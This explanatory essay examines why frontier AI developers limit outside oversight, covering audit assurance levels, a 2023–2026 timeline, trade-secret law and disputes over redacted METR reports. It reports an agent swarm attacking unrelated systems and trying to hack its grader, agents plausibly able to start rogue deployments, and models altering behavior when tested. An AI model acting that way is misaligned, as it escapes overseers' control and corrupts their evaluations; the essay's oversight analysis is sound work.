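# Why AI companies decline independent oversight of model development, and which of their reasons hold up

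## What does independent oversight involve, and what have AI companies refused?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (now merged with SpaceX), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They do most of the checking themselves. Their staff test each new model for dangerous abilities, judge whether its safeguards are good enough for release, and write the public account of what they found. Independent oversight means that people whom the company does not employ or control also examine its models and conduct.

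Outsiders have pressed AI companies to accept independent oversight of model development since at least 2023. The companies have usually agreed that it is a good idea, but they have often declined it or accepted it with limits. Their reasons include trade secrets, security, legal liability and a shortage of qualified reviewers. Whether a reason holds up depends heavily on what the company declined, and public arguments about "oversight" tend to be vague about that.

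### Who the reviewers are

An advisory or oversight board is usually the lightest arrangement. Its few members meet monthly or quarterly, read what the company's staff send them, and give advice or, where the company has agreed to it, instructions. They seldom test anything themselves, so they mostly know what the staff choose to tell them. A company can also use a committee of its own board of directors whose members hold no other job there. These directors have real authority over management, but they owe legal duties to the company they supervise, so they are less independent than outsiders would be.

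An auditor checks an AI company's claims against evidence and a written standard, much as an accountant checks a set of books. The auditor does a defined job, sees non-public material, and issues a conclusion that other people can rely on without seeing that material.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the role to that of the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). The label covers very different amounts of access. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, what it calls employee-like access, meaning tools, documents and staff contacts close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). By contrast, Transluce, a research organization, has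 six weeks on site at OpenAI to assess only the quality of the company's internal tests for behavior such as deception and manipulation (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

Government AI institutes test advanced models. The main examples are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and both have worked with companies that chose to cooperate. Government staff can use classified information about threats, which private reviewers normally cannot.

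One organization can play several of these parts. METR reviewed Anthropic's written risk assessments before it got employee-like access there.

### What they ask to see

Reviewers ask for models, for evaluation results and for internal deliberations, and each of these comes in thinner and thicker versions.

With black-box access, the most limited kind, a reviewer sends text to the model and reads its output, as any paying customer can. A reviewer learns more with the model's safety filters switched off, because failing to get dangerous help from an unfiltered model is stronger evidence that ordinary users will fail too. Reviewers also ask for checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) and for the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals, and white-box access opens all of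 them, including the weights, the numbers set during training that make up the model.

Evaluation results cover the company's own tests, including the logs and methods behind the published scores. They can also include a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Internal deliberations cover who decided what, as recorded in release checklists, warnings that staff raised with their superiors, minutes, and interviews with the people involved.

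Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why a reviewer needs more than a good copy of the model. Some of the worst risks can arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitoring covers every place where the model runs. And models may detect that they are being tested and change their behavior. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehavior, wants to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its first two reasons are hard to dispute, because testing a finished model can't reveal what an earlier model did inside the company.

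Reviewing only the model can lead to what *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls an abstraction error, a finding that is correct about the part examined but misleading about the company. A reviewer might certify a well-behaved public chatbot while the company's engineers run a variant with broader permissions and fewer filters. Or the company might change a filter setting the week after the review, so that the reviewed system is no longer the one in use.

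### Refusing access, refusing publication, refusing power

When a company says no to a reviewer, it may be refusing any of three separate things.

An AI company may refuse access, so that the reviewer never sees the model, the test logs or the meeting minutes. It may grant access but control what the reviewer publishes, usually through a redaction right, which is a contractual right to remove information from the reviewer's report. Or it may allow both access and publication but give the reviewer no power over decisions, so the company can still release the model regardless of what the reviewer reports.

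AI companies have refused most evaluators more than basic access to their models. Brundage and colleagues found that in December 2025 most evaluators still had only black-box access, through the interface that ordinary software developers use. Companies have also refused to let evaluators publish freely, which can be harder to notice when the two sides have a real partnership. Until 2026, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to the companies for approval before it could publish them. Companies' refusal to give reviewers power over decisions gets the least attention, mostly because reviewers have seldom asked for it. Even Amodei's plan for slowing AI development, which relies on outsiders to confirm that companies have taken enough time over safety, has embedded evaluators verify, report and assess but does not let them veto a release.

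Confusing these forms of oversight weakens the arguments of both companies and their critics. A concern about trade secrets is a reason not to publish something, but it takes further argument to justify withholding it from one person bound by a confidentiality agreement. A concern about delay applies most to a reviewer who must sign off before launch, and hardly at all to one who publishes three months afterward. Some critics complain that a company has "shut out" its reviewers when it gave them access and then cut two paragraphs from their report. That may still be objectionable, but as a restriction on publication rather than on access.

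### What an audit is, and how much it can establish

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as a process in which outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Under this definition, a test that uses only the public product is not an audit, and neither is a review with no standard to measure against. They propose that audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by the system, theft of models or data, and harms that emerge from long contact between people and AI, such as emotional dependence.

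Some audits can support more confidence than others, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each level gives auditors all the access of the level below it, plus more.

| Level | Length | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box use of several model versions, chain of thought, filters on or off, a few documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in paperwork | Gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
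| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box use, samples of training logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Trouble in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box use of all models, authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion |
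| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion |

The difference between AAL-1 and AAL-2 matters most at present. At AAL-1, the auditor largely accepts the company's statements without verifying them. A typical conclusion would be that the auditor found no sign, in three weeks of testing, that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor works mainly from evidence gathered directly, reruns a sample of the company's own tests, and checks that the model under review is the one the public is using. The auditor can then report on the company's conduct, for example that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

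A company's refusals therefore limit what an auditor, or anyone else, can honestly conclude about it. AAL-2 requires decision records and interviews across departments, so a developer that shares every model version but withholds its minutes cannot rise above AAL-1. This cap is not a judgment of the developer's safety.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. They counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk (the danger that a model undermines the company's own work) among the first examples. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by early to mid-2026, given investment in methods and in protection for intellectual property. They also suggested, with heavy hedging, that AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and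 AAL-4 late that year. They estimated that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 about $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, but called these figures very uncertain.

Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, founded an institute that promotes AI auditing, and his co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work. Their interest in auditing may make them optimistic about how soon it can be done. The levels are still a useful vocabulary, even for readers who doubt the timetable, because they tie each kind of access to a kind of conclusion.

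### Four checks on a reason

A reason for refusing can be sincere, and even true, and still fail to justify the refusal. Four questions help to tell.

1. Is the harm real? There should be a believable route from the reviewer's access to the damage the company fears, and ideally a case where something similar happened.
2. Would a condition on access prevent it? The reviewer might sign a confidentiality agreement, read the material only on a company machine, or leave certain details out of the published report.
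3. Does the company apply the reason consistently? If it hands the same information to contractors, customers or investors on ordinary terms, it evidently considers those terms safe enough.
4. Does the reason cover what the company refused? A good argument for withholding one document is sometimes made to carry a whole filing cabinet.

Suppose a developer called Northgate is about to release a model. An outside reviewer asks for the model with its safety filters off, a 40-page report on Northgate's biological tests, and the notes of the meeting that approved the release. Northgate refuses all three requests, saying that the test report describes laboratory steps that could help someone make a pathogen.

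The risk of harm is real for the six pages that contain the laboratory steps. Most of it could be avoided if the reviewer read those pages in Northgate's office, took no copies, and kept them out of the public report. Some risk would remain, because people remember what they read. Whether the refusal is consistent depends on how Northgate has shared the report with others. If it had emailed the full report to the contractor that designed the tests, under a standard confidentiality agreement, it would be hard to see why the reviewer could not have it on the same terms. If it had withheld the six pages from most of its own scientists, its worry would look much more serious.

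Northgate's reason does not cover everything it withheld. The meeting notes contain no laboratory steps, so the reason does not apply to them. The unfiltered model is a harder case because it might produce such steps if asked. Northgate would have to make that argument separately, and the likely solution would be to give the reviewer access through a supervised terminal. Northgate therefore has good reasons to redact six pages and to require the reviewer to work on the company's equipment, but it has not yet given a reason that justifies withholding the notes. It may have one, for instance if the notes contain advice from its lawyers, but it should then state that reason, and the same four questions would apply to it.

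### The record from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, seven American companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments at the White House. One was to external red-teaming, in which companies invite outside experts to try to make a model misbehave in areas such as biology and cyberattacks. The promise was modest, because a red-teamer might be a biologist who spends about ten hours probing a model in whatever way comes to mind, whereas a specialist evaluation group uses standardized tests that took thousands of hours to build.

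The specialist testers got less access. METR, then called ARC Evals, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023, but as of 2024 it had apparently received no special access to any new model since. The only recent case publicly known at that time was Google DeepMind's sharing of versions of its Gemini model with outside groups, which seem to have included the UK institute. Those groups got the model with its safety training in place and could not fine-tune it (train it further) to see what it could be made to do. The companies' written policies were more open to outside scrutiny than their practice. OpenAI provided for audits by qualified third parties, Google DeepMind promised to explore how to involve outsiders, and Anthropic listed external audits among its early thoughts about more dangerous future models. None of the companies explained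 much about this gap, although Anthropic said that working with METR had taken considerable scientific and engineering support.

By December 2025, independent oversight had improved slightly. Brundage and colleagues list pilots with the American and British government institutes, a few outside reviews of companies' risk assessments, and an exchange in which OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. They also found that most evaluations took place under confidential, one-off contracts, that companies sometimes did not name their evaluators, and that evaluators depended on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money.

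The largest step toward independent oversight before the autumn of 2026 was a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from February 16 to March 16 of that year. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether AI agents at work inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought, and a wide range of non-public information about how its staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments but lacked the means to make them very robust.

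The companies in the pilot had no right to approve the public report, which METR regards as a clear improvement on its earlier contracts. They could, however, redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves, and METR flagged a redaction only where it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR says that unflagged redactions removed "interesting pieces of color" that supported its key claims. A company could also withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not tell anyone. METR adds that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it pushed back on redactions, and that it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

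METR deserves credit for publishing all this. Its conclusion about the industry probably still holds, since METR states that no undisclosed redaction was important to that conclusion. But readers cannot learn from the report which of the four companies was the most careful, or whether a fifth company withdrew.

Events moved faster after the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, which METR investigated in August 2026. According to Amodei, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack, and tried to hack into the program grading them. He wrote that the incident did little damage, but that a more capable swarm with the same defects could have caused a catastrophe. He also pointed to milder incidents at other companies, including his own. A safety researcher's public resignation from Anthropic that September added to the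 alarm.

On September 12 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. Ough (2026) reports in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that evaluators would get desks, access badges, a view of training and safety procedures, and the right to publish key findings without editorial control from Anthropic. They could also publish what access they had been denied. Measured against the three refusals, Anthropic offered broad access and nearly free publication, but no power over decisions. Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed support within hours, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

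The reviewers answered on September 18 with an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and Brundage's institute. Dozens of people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the letter called for evaluators to have the same access to systems, data, tools and premises as the company's internal assessors. It also called for direct contact with the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation, and several evaluators with different specialties at each company. Of these requests, contact with the board comes closest to giving evaluators power, because it would let them bypass the managers under review, though the directors could still ignore their warnings.

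Eleven days later the White House produced its own document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which senior figures from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up under it. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, and an internal team checks that those controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them again. An independent committee of the board of directors receives all the reports and ensures that problems get fixed.

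The Accord created no legal requirements, though President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as more or less settled. The four layers, as Mascellino describes them, also commit companies to less than the September pledges did. They require an outside auditor, with no mention of employee-like access or a right to publish, so a company could satisfy them with a confidential report to its own directors.

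In November OpenAI signed up four outside groups for embedded assessments (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that the company presented the assessments as fulfilling the Accord without mentioning Altman's pledge. Researchers quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) say the program falls far short of what OpenAI had promised. Amodei now wants a law, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes testing, auditing and embedded evaluators among the principles he thinks it should contain.

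### Company by company

The table lists requests that outsiders made to eight developers, promises the developers made to them, and the outcome of each. "No public reason" means the company gave no reason publicly, though it may have explained itself to the reviewer in private.

| Company | Asked for or promised | Refused or limited | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Employee-like access; free publication of key findings | Publishing all safety-relevant information | Misuse; commercial sensitivity |
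| OpenAI | Employee-like access | Access beyond an agreed scope; publishing some evidence | Confidentiality, for redactions |
| Google | Deep model access (2024); METR's pilot (2026) | Fine-tuning (2024); unredacted publication (2026) | No public reason |
| Meta | METR's pilot | Unredacted publication | No public reason |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Outside auditor, under the Accord | No known refusal; absent from METR's pilot | No public reason for absence |
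| Microsoft | External red-teaming (2023) | No known refusal; absent from METR's pilot | No public reason for absence |
| Amazon | External red-teaming (2023) | No known refusal; absent from METR's pilot | No public reason for absence |
| DeepSeek (China) | No known request | No known refusal | Not applicable |

Anthropic and OpenAI have given the most reasons for withholding access, and they are also the companies that have let outside reviewers in. To do so, they had to write contracts that specified what they were holding back and roughly why. Their rows in the table are therefore the longest, but this doesn't mean their records on oversight are the worst.

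The lower rows are harder to interpret because METR does not say whether it invited xAI, Microsoft or Amazon to its spring pilot. Each may have declined, started and left under the silent exit clause, or never heard from METR, and outsiders cannot tell which. Musk signed the Accord and welcomed Amodei's plan. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is very supportive of embedded evaluators, according to The News International, but neither Microsoft nor Amazon is among the Accord's six signatories. Statements of support are easy to make, but it would be unfair to record a refusal where nobody can show that a reviewer made a request.

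DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them closely without permission. Most reviewers have never had that much access to an American company's models. But outsiders have no more access to DeepSeek's unpublished test results, or to the discussions behind its releases, than they have at other companies.

Other refusals are certain but unexplained, such as the limits Google DeepMind placed on outside testers of Gemini. The four checks can't be applied without a stated reason. Assuming one on the company's behalf, probably security, seems too generous, since only the company knows its reason and it could easily state it. The company might object that an explanation would itself reveal something sensitive, such as a weakness in its defenses, but it can name the kind of information it is protecting without revealing the information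 itself. Anthropic did this when it said that information about computing power and training was too commercially sensitive to publish, which was enough for outsiders to start debating whether it was right.

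## Would outside reviewers expose trade secrets?

Some of an AI company's trade secrets are short enough to remember. Stealing a model's weights requires copying enormous files, but a training method can come down to a few sentences about which data to leave out, or which promising idea failed after six months of work. A rival who learned this could skip the failed experiments that the company had paid for. Compute plans (how much computing power a developer will have, and how it will divide it) are also valuable, because a competitor could use them to estimate when the next model will arrive and what the company is prioritizing.

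A reviewer who does the job well will learn things like this and remember them after the review ends. Other developers would like to hire the people qualified to review a frontier AI developer. A former reviewer could help a new employer without stealing anything, just by saying "I wouldn't bother with that" at the right meeting. The first company would probably never find out, and if it did, a court couldn't undo the disclosure.

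### What trade secret law protects

The main US federal statute on trade secrets, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, covers information that has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily find it out, provided its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. British and EU law use a very similar test. A training recipe, a chip-buying plan and a list of failed experiments could all qualify. A trade secret doesn't have to be registered and has no expiry date, but it gives its owner less protection than a patent would, because competitors may use the same method if they work it out independently or by studying a product they lawfully bought. The law forbids getting the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, and using or revealing it in breach of a duty of confidence.

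Trade secret law requires reasonable secrecy, not absolute secrecy, because companies have to share secrets with employees. Sharing a secret under a confidentiality agreement doesn't normally end the protection, and the agreement is evidence that the owner took care. Protection does end when the owner tells people who owe no duty of confidence. The US Supreme Court made this distinction in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a case about data that a pesticide maker had given to regulators. An AI company can therefore let a reviewer read a secret on confidential terms and keep its legal rights in it, but it loses those rights if it lets the reviewer publish the secret.

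These rights don't fully protect a company, though. It could sue a reviewer who leaked, but a nonprofit evaluator couldn't begin to pay for the loss of a lead worth billions of dollars. The law is weakest when people change jobs. Under the 2016 Act, a court can't stop people from taking a job merely because of what they know, and California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are based, voids most contracts that forbid employees to join a competitor. The companies are right that a confidentiality agreement doesn't remove this risk. But their own researchers pose the same risk, since they know far more than any outside reviewer and often leave for rivals.

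### How a secret might leak

The companies took this risk seriously in negotiations over embedded evaluators in the autumn of 2026. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, and that both feared embedded staff would take proprietary information to rivals (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Reuters via BNN Bloomberg, 2026). One of the two described two measures under discussion: company employees would watch the evaluators as they worked, and an evaluator embedded at one company could not work at another at the same time.

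The second measure addresses the worry well if it applies to individuals. Applying it to whole organizations would do a lot of damage, because there are few competent evaluators and each would have to pick one company. The companies don't seem to have insisted on this, at least for METR, which began its employee-like access at Anthropic in October and signed an agreement with OpenAI in November.

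The minders are harder to justify. A minder can stop a reviewer from photographing a screen but not from remembering what it showed, and memory was the main problem. A log of every file the reviewer opened would deter copying about as well, without a company employee listening to each conversation.

Evaluators also have their own safeguards. In a February post on how it protects confidential information, METR (2026) described six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and even among themselves they refer to it by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practice withholding confidential information under mock questioning. The policy also covers less obvious leaks, such as putting a sensitive name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room display, or betting on a public prediction market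 about something one has inside knowledge of. METR also keeps a log of slips and near-misses.

These rules reduce the risk of a leak without removing it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's acknowledgment that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works out of a shared research center which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges is arguing that METR isn't independent enough, but a company worried about secrets could cite the same facts, since people who share a workplace can easily let something slip. Outsiders have also attacked METR's systems. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public models in March, and had tried in May to reach internal data through an entry point METR had left exposed by mistake. That attempt failed, and METR believes nobody got sensitive information,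 but it called both incidents near-misses.

Anthropic, at least, has judged the risk acceptable several times. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts. For the March 2026 review of the equivalent report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public one. Anthropic then gave METR much deeper access in August, which it probably would not have done if the earlier arrangements had gone badly.

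There is no well-known case of an AI evaluator carrying a developer's secrets to a rival. The one job offer on record came from the developer under review. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a member of the METR team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a role with the company, received an offer and declined it. Such an offer threatens the reviewer's independence more than anyone's trade secrets, and METR had a colleague without that conflict check this person's work.

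### Who decides what readers see

Days after Amodei's September pledge on free publication, OpenAI promised evaluators "editorial independence". *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters timeline in which both companies still wanted strict control over publication in private talks until at least October 5, and Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have moved on by October 8. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all its work with reviewers, and that those it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications. But it keeps the right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI told Reuters that it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts.

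Anthropic's right to approve reports by new firms goes further than is needed to protect trade secrets, because a right to remove the secrets would be enough. Approving the whole report also lets the company hold back a conclusion it thinks is mistaken. That may be reasonable when the reviewers are inexperienced, but the concern is then accuracy, and the company could address it by publishing a reply.

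The terms for METR at Anthropic and for Apollo Research at OpenAI are public in enough detail to compare. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information. METR also kept control of its methods and conclusions.

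OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers a team of six for four months, and Apollo will publish two reports. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo's summary of the terms. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Apollo can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

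Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was off for a week in July. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs. If the logs were incomplete, it would need OpenAI to attest to the engineer's account, and if OpenAI declined, Apollo could report only that it had asked for an attestation and not received one. This rule helps keep Apollo from publishing one person's faulty memory as fact. It does little to protect trade secrets, since OpenAI could already redact anything confidential that an employee told Apollo.

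On redactions alone, OpenAI's terms look better for the public. Anthropic could redact anything non-public and, as METR describes it, this right had no exception for findings the company disliked. OpenAI has accepted such an exception, but how much that exception protects depends on who has the final say when OpenAI and Apollo disagree. Apollo says OpenAI can "request" redactions, which could mean that Apollo may refuse or could just be a polite way to describe a veto. Anthropic's terms have already produced a finished report, while Apollo's engagement began too recently to have produced one.

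### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

METR set out to measure how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because if a company's models help build their successors, the models may improve faster than anyone can check them. The question is also extremely sensitive commercially.

Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending on October 29. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and studied the company's own figures for headcount, AI use, benchmark scores and training compute. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's fuller list, which includes metrics and compute figures for each main stage of training, benchmark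 scores for unreleased models and forecasts of a future model's performance. METR called this access unprecedented, but Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that Anthropic could decline individual requests, and that METR neither asked for nor got the chance to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the team concluded that, on tasks with clear specifications, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at about double their earlier pace, which METR measured between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

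The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. In METR's central analysis, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers are included, the estimate is 1.4.

A reader with only these figures could believe that Anthropic had barely sped up, or that it had nearly tripled its pace. METR had other reasons for settling on a factor of about two, but most of them are missing from the public report. METR writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's highest-level conclusions. A table in the report describes what METR saw but couldn't discuss, which according to Bot Mutiny included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic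 progress (how much more a developer gets from the same computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks are probably the worst loss, because whether research keeps accelerating depends on what might hold it back. METR could report that it had found no clear obstacle, but it couldn't show the analysis.

This review examined the most valuable part of the business more closely than METR's spring pilot had, so its heavier redactions aren't surprising. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions but thought the report worth having if they were necessary. They were still a considerable drawback, since METR itself wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

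Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, a co-founder responsible for the company's scaling policy, publicly defended them in similar terms, as Brinsa reports, and admitted that they made METR's work harder to check.

Secrecy alone doesn't explain everything Anthropic held back. METR had planned to check how the company divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, so Anthropic was refusing access rather than redacting a result. METR was already looking at compute figures for each stage of training, so it's hard to see how showing it one more breakdown would have added commercial risk. Anthropic may have had another reason, such as the staff time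 needed to classify the work.

### The public and private versions of the August risk report

METR could also compare what Anthropic told the public in August with what it wrote privately. According to Brinsa, Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Privately, the company put its central estimate slightly under two and suspected the real figure was lower still, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Brinsa reports that METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

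An acceleration of 1.97 is less than two, so the public sentence was not false about that indicator, but it was misleading because readers would naturally take it to mean that Anthropic was well below the line. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

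Trade secrecy can't explain the wording. Anthropic had already told its rivals roughly how fast it was going. Adding that the true figure was close to two, and possibly above it, would have given them almost nothing useful but would have given everyone else a much better idea of the risk. Anthropic may have had some other reason, or its staff may have written a careless sentence. Either way, outsiders found out only because METR had read the private version and was free to describe the difference.

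### Parliament asks for the full report

On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic asking for the complete METR report. Faisal (2026), in *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*, reports that he gave the company until December 4 to supply it or explain each redaction.

Anthropic refused on the day of the deadline. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, wrote in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company could not give the committee the full report or the omitted material because the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. White said that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, but conceded, "We accept that this makes it hard for others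 to verify METR's work." White called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess, but did not discuss the redactions individually.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for the report in confidence by December 11. He accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee confidentially. He also thought the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

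Byrne has the stronger argument so far. White refused to disclose the material to anyone on the committee, but gave a reason that only supports not publishing it. Members of Parliament don't train frontier models, so for that reason to apply to them, Anthropic would have to argue that they would leak the material.

A company could argue that emailing a full copy of a document to a Commons committee would risk exposing trade secrets. The committee can take evidence in private, but parliamentary privilege protects its members from being sued over what they say in its proceedings, so a confidentiality agreement would have little legal force there. In December 2018 another Commons committee published internal Facebook documents that a California court had sealed, and a company might well hesitate because of that precedent.

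Still, Anthropic has options between emailing a copy and refusing. It could let Byrne and a technical adviser read the report in its London office and take no copies. It could also show the redacted evidence to the UK AI Security Institute, whose staff are used to handling such material, and let the institute tell the committee whether METR's conclusions follow from it. White mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute but did not say whether the institute had seen this evidence.

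### Would publication speed up other developers?

Anthropic's explanation includes a safety argument as well as a commercial one. If its research methods spread, every developer moves faster, including the careless ones, and there is less time to build safeguards. People who think AI is advancing too quickly should take this argument seriously, because publishing those methods would speed up the industry they want to slow down.

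The argument works only if the redacted evidence contains something that rivals don't know and could use, though. Some of it probably does. An account of which bottlenecks matter and which don't would help another company decide where to put its researchers, and the leading developers have the staff and hardware to act on a hint. An overall estimate of algorithmic progress is much less useful, because a rival would learn from it that a certain rate of improvement is possible but not how to achieve it.

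Competitors do learn from each other's public reports, according to Ajeya Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra works at METR, and so has an interest in METR being able to publish, but she often talks to researchers at AI companies. She says they read each other's papers and risk reports to see how other companies handle alignment training and monitoring, and that publication is the main way they learn about one another's work, because sharing details privately is so difficult socially and legally. This supports Anthropic in one respect, since its rivals' engineers would certainly read an unredacted report. But Cotra also finds that these documents rarely contain enough practical detail to be as helpful as they could be, and a report written to establish how fast research is going wouldn't normally explain how to speed it up.

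Cotra wants rivals to learn from each other about safety. Developers can't agree on common standards without knowing what the others do, and outside scientists, who have less to gain from speed, can't take part in the discussion without evidence. She adds that readers can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one only if evaluators show their evidence. She accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions, so her disagreement with Anthropic is mostly about how much to redact. A monitoring technique ought to be much easier to publish than a training technique.

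Anthropic's hardest claim to establish is that publishing would do more harm than good overall. The finding that AI research is accelerating is one of the best arguments for slowing it down, and governments are less likely to act on a finding they can't check. Publishing the evidence might speed up rivals by a few weeks and bring regulation forward by a year, or it might speed up rivals a lot and have no political effect. Nobody has measured either effect. White is fair to call this a "trade-off", but at present the company deciding whether to publish also benefits commercially from secrecy.

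The safety argument also assumes that Anthropic is more careful than the companies behind it, because keeping its methods secret preserves its lead. Many people believe that it is, but those who don't will see only a commercial reason for the secrecy. Anthropic does let outsiders see how fast it is going. It allowed METR to publish the headline rate, and Mowshowitz notes that some weeks earlier, in a document accompanying a model release, it had put its own speedup at 1.5 times or more. Except for the August wording, it has fairly consistently released overall rates and withheld the details behind them.

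### Which information needs protecting

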